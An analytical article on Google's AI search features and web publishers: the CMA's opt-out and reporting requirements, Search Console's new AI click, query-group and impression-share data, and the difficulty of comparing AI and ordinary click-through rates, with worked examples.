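Before the control existed, Cohen and Davies (2026) argued in *Opt-out remedies will not fix AI overviews* that an opt-out neither protects publishers' business models nor gives them a meaningful choice. In their response to the CMA, they said publishers' weak bargaining position against Google had undermined their right under a European Union copyright law to refuse the use of their content or demand a fee. They thought a mandatory licensing scheme would work better. The comparison with the European law fits publishers that depend on Google for most of their readers, but it fits less well for a subscription site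 that gets few readers from search.

### What happened to sites that opted out

The search specialist Cyrus Shepard tried the control and published the results on 5 November in *We Opted Out of Google AI Search* (Shepard, 2026). Shepard concluded that links in AI answers were "significantly more important than we thought" and warned that opting out would probably reduce a site's traffic. In one example search, the results page had three AI links to the site and one ordinary link, and opting out would leave only the ordinary one.

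Four days later, Southern (2026), in *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks*, reported on a site that had opted out to estimate how many of its clicks came from AI Overviews and AI Mode. This was probably Shepard's test, so the two articles should not count as separate evidence. Clicks on the site's ordinary listings may also have risen. For example, if a site with 1,000 clicks lost the 210 from AI answers but its 790 ordinary clicks rose by 5%, it would have about 830 left, a fall of 17% rather than 21%.

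The 21% estimate is well above the 8% of clicks that went to links inside AI Overviews in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, but it includes AI Mode and describes one site, while the 8% covers clicks to many sites. A single result cannot show what a typical site would lose, but it suggests that the AI features can supply a substantial part of a site's traffic.

Most large publishers waited to use the control. In November Chris Dicker, whose company owns the product review site Trusted Reviews, said that "everyone is holding off" until they had click data. According to Abu-Fadel, Dicker expected the figures shortly before Black Friday, when publishers would be reluctant to risk their visibility on Google, but they arrived four days after it. The Economist had not tested the control either, although its head of generative AI had described the British order in July as a way to experiment.

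Google has not published a count of the sites that opted out. By 3 January 2027 it must send the CMA its first compliance report, including data on publishers' use of the control. The CMA expects to make Google publish a summary or a non-confidential version of the report.

The first report covers the period up to 3 December, and publishers had click figures for only the last three days of it. Low use of the setting in that period could therefore reflect caution as easily as satisfaction. Stuart Forrest, formerly of the magazine publisher Bauer Media, told Digiday he feared Google would present a low number as proof that publishers were happy with AI search.

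### Control over sections and single pages

The British order requires Google to let publishers withhold whole sections and individual pages from AI answers. The CMA set a deadline of 3 December 2026 for sections and 3 March 2027 for pages. Its decision allows the extra three months only for pages, although PPC Land gave the later date for both. Owners can already exclude a section if they register it as a separate property.

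Page-level control would let a newspaper keep its recipes out of AI answers while its news reports stay in, even if both are in the same section. Google objected that it would have to fetch pages repeatedly to check their settings, which would be costly, and that users would get inconsistent results. The CMA saw no evidence that more fetching would be needed. Two publishing groups told it that Google could use a tag in each page, as it already does for other instructions. Google later accepted that page-level control was feasible but asked for nine months to build it.

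The method matters for large sites because an editor could not realistically change thousands of pages by hand. The CMA requires the controls to be "effective and efficient", but Google argued against having to make them automatic, fast or compatible with other companies' systems.

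## November and December 2026: clicks and other figures are added

*Google Search Console Generative AI Performance Report Data Bug* (Schwartz, 2026) relayed Google's confirmation that a logging error made the AI report for Search count too few impressions from 9 to 11 November. Google wrote that the error "affects data logging only", so AI answers still linked to sites as usual. Google put a note on the chart for those days, but its notice did not give the size of the undercount.

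Site owners could easily mistake the dip for a real drop, because Google began a core update, a broad change to its ranking systems, on 10 November.

### Telling a fault from a real fall

Suppose a gardening site normally gets 1,000 AI impressions a day, and its report shows 600 on each of the three faulty days. If the number returns to 1,000 on 12 November, the fault is enough to explain the dip. If it settles at 800, something else probably happened too, and the core update is an obvious candidate. The owner can leave out the faulty days and compare 2 to 8 November with 12 to 18 November, since each is a full week.

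The fault is harder to recognise in a weekly chart, where the week of 8 to 14 November would show 5,800 impressions instead of 7,000. The chart would not show that this 17% drop came from only three days.

A site owner who looked on 10 November had no later data for comparison and no note from Google, but could still check the page and country tables for signs of the cause. A logging error would probably lower most rows at once, while a ranking change tends to help some pages and hurt others.

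The overall performance report can help show whether a page really lost AI links, but only for some pages. Google named only the AI report in its notice, so overall impressions should have been unaffected. A real loss of AI links would also lower the overall impressions of a page that appears almost entirely in AI answers. If the page also ranks among the ordinary results for the same searches, its overall impressions would stay level whether or not the loss was real, because Google counts the two links as one impression.

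A count of clicks from AI answers would have been a better check, but the report did not yet have one.

### How Google counts AI clicks

In *Google Search Console To Add Click Data For Generative AI Features Report*, published on 29 November, Schwartz (2026) cited an anonymous source who said click data would arrive within weeks. Schwartz guessed that Google would start with a limited number of users. Two days later, Google began releasing the data to sites worldwide. Google wrote on its blog for site owners, "Starting today, we are adding clicks and average CTR to both reports" (quoted in Sanchez, 2026, *Search Console AI Clicks*).

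In the Search report, a click means that a user "clicked to your site from a generative AI feature in Google Search", according to the help page that Schwartz quoted. Google calculates click-through rate the same way as in its other reports. It also supplied past data, so owners did not have to wait three months for a first comparison. Sanchez, who runs a web agency, could look up clicks back to 5 September.

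The AI report counts a click only when the reader uses the link in the AI answer. Suppose an AI Overview links to a site's lawn guide, which also ranks third among the ordinary results. A reader who opens the guide from the overview adds a click to both the AI report and the overall report. A reader who reads the overview and then opens the ordinary link adds a click only to the overall report. In that case, the AI report has an impression without a click, even if the overview persuaded the reader to visit.

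CTR also depends on whether Google counts impressions by property or by page. Suppose an overview links to two pages of one site in 1,000 searches, and 20 readers open the first page. The chart, which counts by property, shows 1,000 impressions and a CTR of 2%. The page table, which counts by page, shows 1,000 impressions for each page, so adding up the downloaded table gives 20 clicks from 2,000 impressions, or 1%.

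The November fault also affects these rates. If the gardening site got 20 AI clicks a day, its true CTR for the week of 8 to 14 November was 2% (140 ÷ 7,000). Because 1,200 impressions are missing, the report would show 2.4% (140 ÷ 5,800). This assumes that Google logged the clicks correctly, which its notice doesn't confirm. The notice mentioned only impressions, but the report had no other measure at the time. Over three months, the distortion is small.

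Clicks are easier than impressions to divide between AI answers and ordinary results. Google merges an AI impression and an ordinary impression from the same search into one, but each click belongs to a particular link. Subtracting AI clicks from overall clicks should therefore give a good estimate of ordinary clicks, as long as both reports use the same dates and search type.

The CTR of ordinary results remains uncertain. If a site has 10,000 overall impressions and 300 overall clicks, including 4,000 impressions and 60 clicks from AI features, its AI CTR is 1.5% and its ordinary results received 240 clicks. Those results had between 6,000 and 10,000 impressions, depending on how often the site appeared in both AI features and ordinary results, so their CTR was between 2.4% and 4%. That whole range is above 1.5%, which means readers clicked ordinary results at a higher rate. If the site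 had 120 AI clicks instead, its AI CTR would be 3% and its ordinary CTR between 1.8% and 3%, so the owner could conclude only that the ordinary rate was no higher.

Even this method may not work for Discover. Wilson-Beales found nothing in Google's help pages about whether the main Discover totals include the AI figures, and he advises publishers not to add the AI figures to those totals or subtract them.

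### Topics instead of searches

The second addition, query groups, is meant to show what people were looking for when an AI answer linked to a site. Google said the groups "organize searches into digestible topics". For example, a site owner might see "lawn weeds" instead of several hundred differently worded questions.

Google said it left out users' questions to protect privacy, because "so many of these queries are one-of-a-kind". For example, someone might ask which weed killer is safe for a child with kidney disease who plays in a garden by a particular river. If Search Console listed that question beside a page that received one AI click that day, the site's owner might find the matching visit in the server logs and learn something private about the visitor.

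In the overall report, Google protects such users by leaving rare searches out of the list, though it still counts them in the chart total. This method would work poorly for AI answers if most questions are rare. If 950 of 1,000 questions about lawns were unique, the list could cover at most the other 50, while a group could cover all 1,000.

Google already had groups for searches in general, which it introduced in October 2025 in the Insights report, a simplified summary within Search Console. Search Engine Roundtable's *Query Groups Report Comes To Google Search Console Insights* (2025) quotes Google as saying that AI forms the groups and that they "may evolve and change over time". Google adds up the clicks from all the searches in a group and names the group after the best-performing search, according to Google's *Insights report*. A site owner can open a group to see its individual searches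 in the overall report.

The AI groups cannot work quite the same way if Google keeps individual questions private. A site owner could not open the "lawn weeds" group and read every question in it, and Google could not safely name a group after a question that only one person had asked. The owner would not see the details that make long questions informative, such as a worry about a dog, a limited budget or a method that has already failed. A follow-up question such as "and in winter?" would lose its connection to the earlier questions.

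Google says the groups cover what users search for, unlike the grounding queries in Microsoft's report. A site owner interested in readers' needs would probably prefer Google's version, but Microsoft's would show more about how the AI found a page.

The groups can change, so an apparent trend may only reflect a change in how Google groups questions. Suppose the group "lawn weeds" brings a site 500 AI clicks in November. In December, Google moves the questions about pets into a new group, "pet-safe weed killer". The new group gets 120 clicks and "lawn weeds" gets 380. To the owner, interest in lawn weeds seems to have fallen by 24%, although the site still received 500 clicks in total.

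*Google Search Consolidated Its AI Documentation* (Schwartz, 2026) reported on 2 December that Google's updated guide suggests using the groups that are "trending up" for ideas about what to publish next. In the existing Insights report, Google orders its "trending up" lists by the change in the number of clicks, not by the percentage change. If the AI groups follow the same rule, a topic that grows from 1,000 clicks to 1,100 will rank above one that grows from 5 to 80, even though the smaller topic might be the better idea for a new article.

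Small sites may also not get groups for AI answers. Google currently groups searches only for sites with a significant amount of search data and shows other sites a plain list. A plain list for AI answers would expose the questions that Google wants to keep private.

### AI impression share

The third addition, AI impression share, compares a site's visibility in AI answers with a larger total. According to Sanchez, Google presents it by topic, in bands of 20 percentage points. This could show whether a site's AI impressions rose because it appeared in a larger share of answers or only because there were more answers on the topic.

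The meaning of the percentage depends on the total that Google divides by. If 1,000 AI answers about lawns each link to five different sites, a gardening site that appears in 300 of those answers is in 30% of the answers but has only 6% of the 5,000 links. The first figure shows how often a reader of an AI answer could find the site, and the second shows how much of the available space it occupies. An owner has to know which one Google means before using the figure to compare a site with its competitors.

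The bands limit what an owner can learn from either figure. If the first band runs from 0 to 20%, shares of 1% and 19% fall into the same band, while a change from 19% to 21% moves the site into the next one. A fall from 10% to 8%, like the one that rising impressions hid in the earlier lawn example, would not change the band.

The owner of a site with a larger share can use the band to estimate how many AI answers Google shows on a topic. If a site has 300 AI impressions about lawns and its share of AI answers is between 20% and 40%, there were between 750 and 1,500 such answers. An exact share would let the owner calculate the exact total, so the bands also hide exactly how many AI answers Google shows on each topic.

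Clicks and CTR were live on 1 December, but it is less clear when query groups and impression share arrived. Southern (2026), in *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews & AI Mode*, described these two as still "coming" that day. The next day, Google's guide explained how to use them, and on 6 December Sanchez wrote about them in the present tense. Some site owners probably had them by then, but these sources do not show that all did.

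### What the new figures leave out

Google still combines AI Overviews and AI Mode, so a site's AI CTR can change merely because people move from one to the other.

At launch, the Search Console API, which lets other software collect data automatically, did not include AI impressions or AI clicks. Wilson-Beales pointed out that publishers had to look at the reports in Search Console or download them by hand. This is a minor nuisance for someone with one site, but an agency with 40 clients would have to make 80 downloads a month to keep a copy of both reports for each. Commercial tools that rely on the API could not analyse the figures at all.

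Google may have wanted to test the reports first. When site owners asked in 2025 for API access to the original query groups, Google's John Mueller replied that it was "a bit soon" and that he preferred to wait until the company was sure a feature was useful and would last. The same reasoning could apply to the AI reports, which Google had changed substantially within six months.

It is still unclear whether the AI report counts clicks on Top Stories headlines inside AI Overviews, which is a further problem for news publishers. Google's definition refers to clicks "from a generative AI feature". A headline inside an overview could fit that description, but Top Stories is also an older, ordinary search feature.

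Whether the report counts clicks on Top Stories headlines could change how a publisher interprets its CTR. Suppose an article gets 10,000 AI impressions, and readers click its source link in the overview 100 times and its Top Stories headline 150 times. If the report includes both, the article's CTR is 2.5%. The publisher might conclude that readers often check the sources of AI answers, even though most of the clicks were on a Top Stories headline, a format readers have known for years.

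Wilson-Beales suggests choosing ten stories with a high AI CTR, searching for their main topics while they are still current, and taking screenshots of where the links appear. The screenshots can show a publisher whether its articles appear in such rows, but not which link readers clicked or how Google counted the click.

### How the figures compare with the British order

Google released the click figures worldwide before the CMA's 3 December deadline, as Merca2's *Google abre a los editores de todo el mundo los datos* (2026) reported. The table compares what Google had provided in early December with the order and the CMA's guidance on meeting it.

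| What the CMA ordered or expected | What Google had provided |
|---|---|
| Impressions, clicks and CTR for each publisher | All three, in Search Console |
| Figures separate from ordinary results | A separate report for Search, with AI Overviews and AI Mode combined, as the CMA allows |
| A commonly accessible platform | Search Console, without API access |
| Labels on visits from AI features | Advice on identifying visits from Search; a separate AI label not established |
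| A public explanation of how AI answers credit sources | A page on attribution and factuality |
| An opt-out for sections of a site | Available for sections registered as separate properties |
| An opt-out for single pages | Not due until 3 March 2027 |

Google had met the main demand for figures, though it calculates the click-through rate slightly differently from the CMA's description. The CMA's *Publisher CR Interpretative Notes* describe the rate as the percentage of users who click a publisher's link after an AI feature has displayed that publisher's content. Google divides clicks by impressions, and one user can account for several of each. If 1,000 people each see a link in two AI Mode responses and 20 of them open it once, the rate is 2% under the CMA's description and 1% under Google's method. The difference is unlikely to put Google in breach, because the CMA's formula appears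 only in its guidance, not in the order.

The missing API access does not conflict with the notes either, since they require only a commonly accessible platform.

The labels the CMA expects on visits from AI features are harder to assess. The CMA's August summary lists this referral data separately from impressions, clicks and click-through rate. The PPA, a British publishers' association, also told its members that Google must share both clicks and referral traffic from AI features.

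A click total cannot replace such labels. If Search Console reports 300 AI clicks to a newspaper, and the newspaper's software records 8,000 visits from Google, 12 of which led to new subscriptions, the newspaper still doesn't know whether any of those subscribers came from an AI answer.

On 2 December, Google added "information about identifying Search traffic in your own web analytics" to its guide, according to Schwartz. That description covers visits from Search as a whole, which analytics programs could already recognise. The CMA expected Google to mark visits from AI features separately, but the description does not show that Google had begun to do so.

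Google's updated guide links to a page about attribution and factuality for readers who want to know how Google selects and shows links. It also advises owners to correct factual errors on their pages so that AI answers represent them accurately. The CMA expects Google to cover further points, including how it monitors the accuracy of its credits and how publishers can report a wrong or missing one.

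Google's first compliance report should show whether the company believes it has met the requirement for labels. The CMA's *Publisher CR Compliance Reporting Notice* requires Google to list the changes it made and any earlier practices it relies on, and to explain how it assessed its own compliance.

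## December 2026: what the first click figures show

Google published a comparison along with the click figures. Loew wrote on 1 December that among sites that get daily impressions in Google's AI search features, "50% see a higher click-through rate from those features than from Search ...". This compares each site's click-through rate for links in AI answers with its rate across all of Search, including the AI answers.

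Google did not say how large the differences are. A site with an AI click rate of 2.1% and an overall rate of 2% is in the successful half, and so is a site with 6% and 2%. In the other half, people might click AI links slightly less often than links in the rest of Search, or almost never. Every site also counts equally, so a hobby blog with ten AI impressions a day has the same weight as a newspaper with a million.

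Some small sites fall into one half rather than the other by chance. If readers click a site's AI links 2% of the time, 100 impressions will bring two clicks on average, but there is about a 13% chance that they will bring none.

Wilson-Beales wrote that he would not repeat Google's claim in a board meeting without first looking at the site's own figures.

### The first independent checks

Only a site's owner and anyone the owner gives access can see its figures, so nobody outside Google can draw a random sample of sites. The people who ran the checks used the sites they had access to.

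On the day of Google's announcement, *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR* (Southern, 2026) reported that, across ten sites, the click-through rate (CTR) for AI Overviews and AI Mode together was less than half the CTR for web search. A sample of ten can easily miss whole kinds of site, and one large site can dominate a combined rate.

In *Google AI Mode & AI Overview Click Through Rates Aren't All Bad*, Barry Schwartz (2026) looked at about ten sites. Together they had 165 million AI impressions and about 250,000 AI clicks, a click-through rate of 0.15%. The rates for individual sites ranged from 0.09% to 4.74%. Half were below 1%, and three were above 3.5%.

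A single site had 92.8% of the impressions and 68.5% of the clicks, so its click rate works out to about 0.11%. The combined rate for the other sites works out to about 0.66%, more than four times the published average. Neither rate is typical of a site in the group.

Schwartz's own site, Search Engine Roundtable, had an AI rate of 0.7% and an overall rate of 0.4% for the same period. He saw the same pattern at many similar sites and the reverse at others. He also polled his followers on X and LinkedIn, where those who reported a higher overall rate slightly outnumbered those who reported a higher AI rate. That is close to Google's even split, although people chose whether to answer, and a consultant with 30 clients had one vote, just like the owner of one blog.

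Wilson-Beales found a lower AI click-through rate (CTR) on most of the sites he checked. AI links still brought the typical site a noticeable minority of its web search clicks. AI impressions rose on every site between the two periods he compared, while AI CTR fell on most. The sites may not have lost readers, since clicks can rise even when CTR falls. Wilson-Beales writes for publishers and conceded that his sites "aren't a fair sample of the web".

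The gap was wider in Discover. On most of the publisher sites, AI features accounted for a large share of the site's visibility there but a much smaller share of its clicks, and one site had almost no AI traffic in Discover. Wilson-Beales suggests that people may learn enough from the AI items to move on without opening the article, or that Google may show these items for stories that would have attracted few clicks anyway. Publishers lose readers only under the first explanation, and the report can't show which is right.

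On two sites he also divided the pages with the most AI clicks into recent and older articles. The recent ones had a higher AI CTR on both sites, but they also had a higher CTR in Search as a whole, so the difference may have more to do with news than with AI. Choosing pages by their AI clicks leaves out articles that AI answers often linked to but hardly anyone opened, which makes the rates of both groups look higher than they are. The older articles still brought a useful share of the clicks.

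Sanchez found the opposite of Wilson-Beales's main result. Among his web agency's small-business clients, most sites had a higher click rate from AI answers than from regular search. This may be because someone looking for a roofer still has to contact one after reading the AI answer, while someone looking for news may already have it. The agency sells search marketing, so it benefits if clients believe AI answers bring them customers.

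In *Google's Generative AI Click Reports In GSC*, the search consultant Marie Haynes (2026) also used her own data for a guide to what site owners can do with the reports. Data from one consultant can illustrate a method, but many readers of sites about search, such as hers and Schwartz's, study Google's results for a living and may open the sources of an AI answer more often than other people do.

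### Half the sites ahead, the total far behind

Google's claim and the ten-site check can both be right, because Google counted sites, while a combined rate gives more weight to sites with more impressions. This invented example with four sites shows the difference.

| Site | AI clicks / impressions | AI CTR | Overall clicks / impressions | Overall CTR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 6 / 100 | 6% | 40 / 1,000 | 4% |
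| B | 10 / 200 | 5% | 80 / 2,000 | 4% |
| C | 500 / 50,000 | 1% | 6,000 / 200,000 | 3% |
| D | 300 / 30,000 | 1% | 3,000 / 100,000 | 3% |
| All four | 816 / 80,300 | 1.0% | 9,120 / 303,000 | 3.0% |

Sites A and B have a higher CTR in AI answers than in Search overall, so Google could truthfully write that 50% of these sites do. But the four sites' combined CTR in AI answers is only a third of their combined overall CTR, because C and D have more than 99% of the AI impressions. Averaging the four sites' CTRs gives 3.25% for AI answers and 3.5% overall, which makes the two look nearly equal.

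Google's count of sites can help the owner of a small site judge whether a high AI CTR is unusual. A regulator who wants to know how often AI links lead to visits across the web needs the combined rate, which Google has not published.

Combining rates does not explain why Wilson-Beales found lower AI rates on most of his sites, since he, like Google, counted sites. His choice of sites may explain the result, as news publishers could belong mainly to the half of Google's sites with lower AI rates. With so few sites, the result could also be due to chance. If exactly half of all sites had a lower AI rate, ten sites picked at random would include seven or more of them about 17% of the time. The same caution applies to the opposite result from Sanchez's clients.

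### Why the two rates are hard to compare

A low click-through rate for links in AI answers may come partly from the kinds of searches that produce those answers. The marketing agency Seer Interactive found that AI Overviews consistently appear on kinds of searches that already drew fewer clicks, probably ones where people had long found what they needed without leaving Google. Links in ordinary results might have done no better on the same searches.

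The type of page also matters. For the agency Siege Media, Mankle (2026) analysed click data from 143 sites by industry and page type in *Google AI CTR Benchmarks*. Four days later, Southern (2026) reported in *Google AI CTR Beat Regular CTR By Page Type, Except On Homepages* that AI links had a lower CTR than regular results across whole sites, but a higher one when the same pages were compared, for every page type except homepages. The two articles may describe the same data, so they should not count as separate evidence.

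A site's homepage can cause this apparent contradiction. Many people who search for a company by name want its homepage and click it immediately, which raises the site's ordinary CTR. AI answers link more often to articles. Each cell in the invented figures below gives clicks, impressions and CTR.

| | Ordinary results | AI answers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Homepage | 800 / 2,000 (40%) | 20 / 100 (20%) |
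| Articles | 200 / 20,000 (1%) | 150 / 10,000 (1.5%) |
| Whole site | 1,000 / 22,000 (4.5%) | 170 / 10,100 (1.7%) |

Readers are more likely to open an article from an AI answer than from an ordinary result, but the whole site's click-through rate (CTR) from AI answers is less than half its rate from ordinary results. The owner can remove the effect of differences in the mix of pages shown by applying the ordinary rates to the pages that AI answers linked to. At those rates, 100 impressions of the homepage and 10,000 of articles would bring 40 + 100 = 140 clicks, a CTR of 1.4%, which is slightly lower than the AI links' actual CTR.

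Even comparing the same page's figures in AI answers and ordinary results is imperfect, because the page may appear for different searches. For example, AI answers may link to a lawn guide when people ask a detailed question about moss, while ordinary results show it to people who type "lawn care". Google's query groups may give site owners a rough idea of these differences.

Google's counting rules distort the comparison in both directions. One difference makes AI links look better than they are, because an ordinary result gets an impression even if nobody scrolls down to it, while a link in an AI Overview has to be scrolled into view. Suppose a page is near the bottom of the results in 1,000 searches, 400 people scroll that far and 12 click. Its ordinary click-through rate is 1.2%, but under the rule for AI Overviews it would be 3%, because only the 400 would count.

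Follow-up questions in AI Mode work against AI links, because a link repeated in the next response gets another impression.

The overall CTR includes AI links, which makes them look worse by comparison when a page appears twice in the same search. For example, suppose a page appears both in an AI Overview and among the ordinary results in 1,000 searches, and readers see both links each time. If 20 readers click the AI link and 20 click the ordinary one, each link has a CTR of 2%. The overall report adds the clicks but, under Google's rules, counts the two appearances in each search as one impression, so it shows 40 clicks from 1,000 impressions, or 4%. The AI link's CTR is therefore half the overall figure, even though it is the same as the ordinary link's.

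If Google counts this way, its 50% may understate how many sites have AI links that do better than their ordinary links. When a site's AI rate is above its overall rate, removing the AI clicks and impressions leaves a lower rate for everything else, and restoring the ordinary impressions that Google merged lowers it further. Every site in the 50% therefore also has a higher rate for AI links than for ordinary ones, and some of the other sites may too. The unseen ordinary results bias the comparison in the opposite direction, so Google would need to publish more data to settle how well AI links do when people see both kinds.

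The 1% that Chapekis and colleagues measured in 2025 is the share of visits to a page with an AI Overview that led to a click on any source in the overview, whereas Search Console gives the rate for a single site. If an overview links to four sites and 1% of visits lead to a click on one of them, the average rate per site is 0.25%. A site with an AI CTR of 1% would then have four times the average rate.

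### Visits that never happened

None of these rates measures how many visits AI answers have taken away. A reader who stops after learning enough from an AI Overview adds an impression without a click, but so does one who would never have clicked anything. If the overview does not link to the site, the AI report records neither reader.

A site can therefore have a higher CTR in AI answers than in Search overall and still be losing visits to them. For example, a site might rank among the ordinary results for 10,000 searches, all with an AI Overview. The overviews show links to the site in 5,000 of those searches and bring 200 clicks, an AI CTR of 4%. The ordinary links bring another 100 clicks, for a total of 300 and an overall CTR of 3%. If the same searches would have brought 400 clicks without the overviews, the site has lost 100, but if they would have brought 250, it has gained 50. Search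 Console would show the same figures in both cases because it counts only the clicks people made.

A site owner can use separate click figures to detect a smaller kind of displacement, in which clicks move from the site's ordinary links to its own AI links, by changing some pages and leaving comparable ones alone. *Google AI Impressions Moved With No Clear Traffic Change In 10 Tests* (Southern, 2026), published on 30 November, describes one company's tests of changes to web pages. Most of the changes that affected AI impressions had no clear effect on visits from unpaid search results.

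There are at least two possible reasons. The extra AI links may have attracted readers who would otherwise have used the ordinary link, leaving the total unchanged. Or the effect may have been too small to detect. At an AI CTR of 1%, 2,000 extra impressions bring 20 clicks, which would be hard to notice on pages that get 5,000 visits a month. If later tests show AI clicks on the changed pages rising and ordinary clicks falling by the same amount, that would support the first explanation.

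Measuring all the visits lost to AI answers requires an experiment that randomly hides the answers from some people and shows them to others. The two groups ask similar questions at the same time of year and see the same rankings, so a lasting difference in clicks must come from the AI answers or from chance. Agarwal and Sen ran such an experiment with a browser extension. Stephanie Wang and colleagues published a second in August, which Lazuk (2026) discussed for search marketers in *Examining New Research, "AI in Search Reduces Publisher Referrals"*. Liu (2026) reports in *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* that both experiments found AI Overviews cut clicks to websites by about 40% on the searches where they appeared.

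Such experiments give an average over many sites. A thousand participants would visit any one gardening site too rarely to show how many clicks it had lost, so only Google could run the test for individual sites. It could hide AI answers from a random 1% of users and tell each site how many clicks came from that group. If a large newspaper got 600 clicks from the 1% and 49,500 from everyone else, it could estimate that the larger group would have produced 600 × 99 = 59,400 clicks if AI answers had been hidden from them too. The estimated loss would be 9,900 clicks, or about 17%.

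Even this estimate would be rough. The 600 could easily have been 550 or 650 by chance, which would put the loss anywhere from about 5,000 to 15,000 clicks. The owner of a site with only six clicks from the 1% would learn almost nothing. Google could help small sites by publishing averages for groups of them, such as local shops or recipe blogs.

### What opt-outs can measure

Site owners can also use the opt-out control to measure what a site gains from its links while other sites remain in the AI answers, but not what sites as a whole lose because of the answers.

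One site opting out on one date is weak evidence of how opting out affects clicks. In October, before Google had released any click figures, *Google AI Overviews & AI Mode 0.9% Click-Through Rate* (Schwartz, 2026) described a small opt-out study that put the click-through rate of AI links at about 0.9%. Clicks in the main web results also fell after that opt-out, but in November Southern reported a possible rise in clicks on a site's regular listings after it opted out. Search Console counts AI clicks in its web totals, so the fall might be partly or wholly due to the lost AI clicks. But ordinary clicks also change with the season, the news and Google's rankings, and data from one site can't separate these effects from those of the opt-out.

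Staggered opt-outs would be a better test. Forty similar sites could agree to opt out, ten a month for four months, in an order set by random draw. In the first month, researchers would compare the ten sites that had opted out with the 30 still waiting. A ranking update or the Christmas holidays would affect both groups, and researchers could use the later opt-outs to check whether the result repeated at other times. The random draw matters because owners who choose their own dates may opt out when their traffic is already falling.

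Researchers could also look for sites that opted out on their own, but Liu found hardly any. He studied US Google results pages, mainly to see whether sites that had blocked AI crawlers (programs that collect web text for AI companies) would use the new control. Outsiders can't see which sites use it, so he looked for sites that kept their ordinary rankings but no longer had links in AI Overviews.

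A week after the control opened worldwide, AI Overviews still linked to more than 99.5% of 14,871 sites that blocked at least one AI crawler. To study a longer period, Liu used three results pages for each of 129,057 search terms, two from before 31 August and one from after. By mid-November, the share of highly ranked sites without AI links had not risen. Relative to sites that blocked no AI crawlers, sites that blocked Google's own AI training had links slightly more often than before. That estimate depends on limiting the weight of very large sites. It turns negative without the limit and becomes small and statistically insignificant when Liu leaves out the ten largest sites.

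Liu concludes that most sites were in AI Overviews because it suited them better than leaving, even if leaving carried no penalty in ordinary search. The method would miss sites that excluded only a few sections, or that left and returned between two captures. Blocking AI crawlers is also an imperfect sign of wanting to leave AI answers, since nearly two thirds of the sites that blocked Google's AI training did so through a one-click setting from the internet company Cloudflare.

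Zyppy, Cyrus Shepard's company, was the only site Liu knew to have publicly announced an opt-out, which lasted from 1 to 29 September. Zyppy reported that its AI impressions fell by more than 99% within an hour. In Liu's data, AI Overviews linked to Zyppy on six of the ten results pages where it ranked highly before the opt-out, and on none of seven during it.

Liu's data end on 19 November, twelve days before site owners could see their AI clicks. Owners who were waiting for those figures may since have decided differently.
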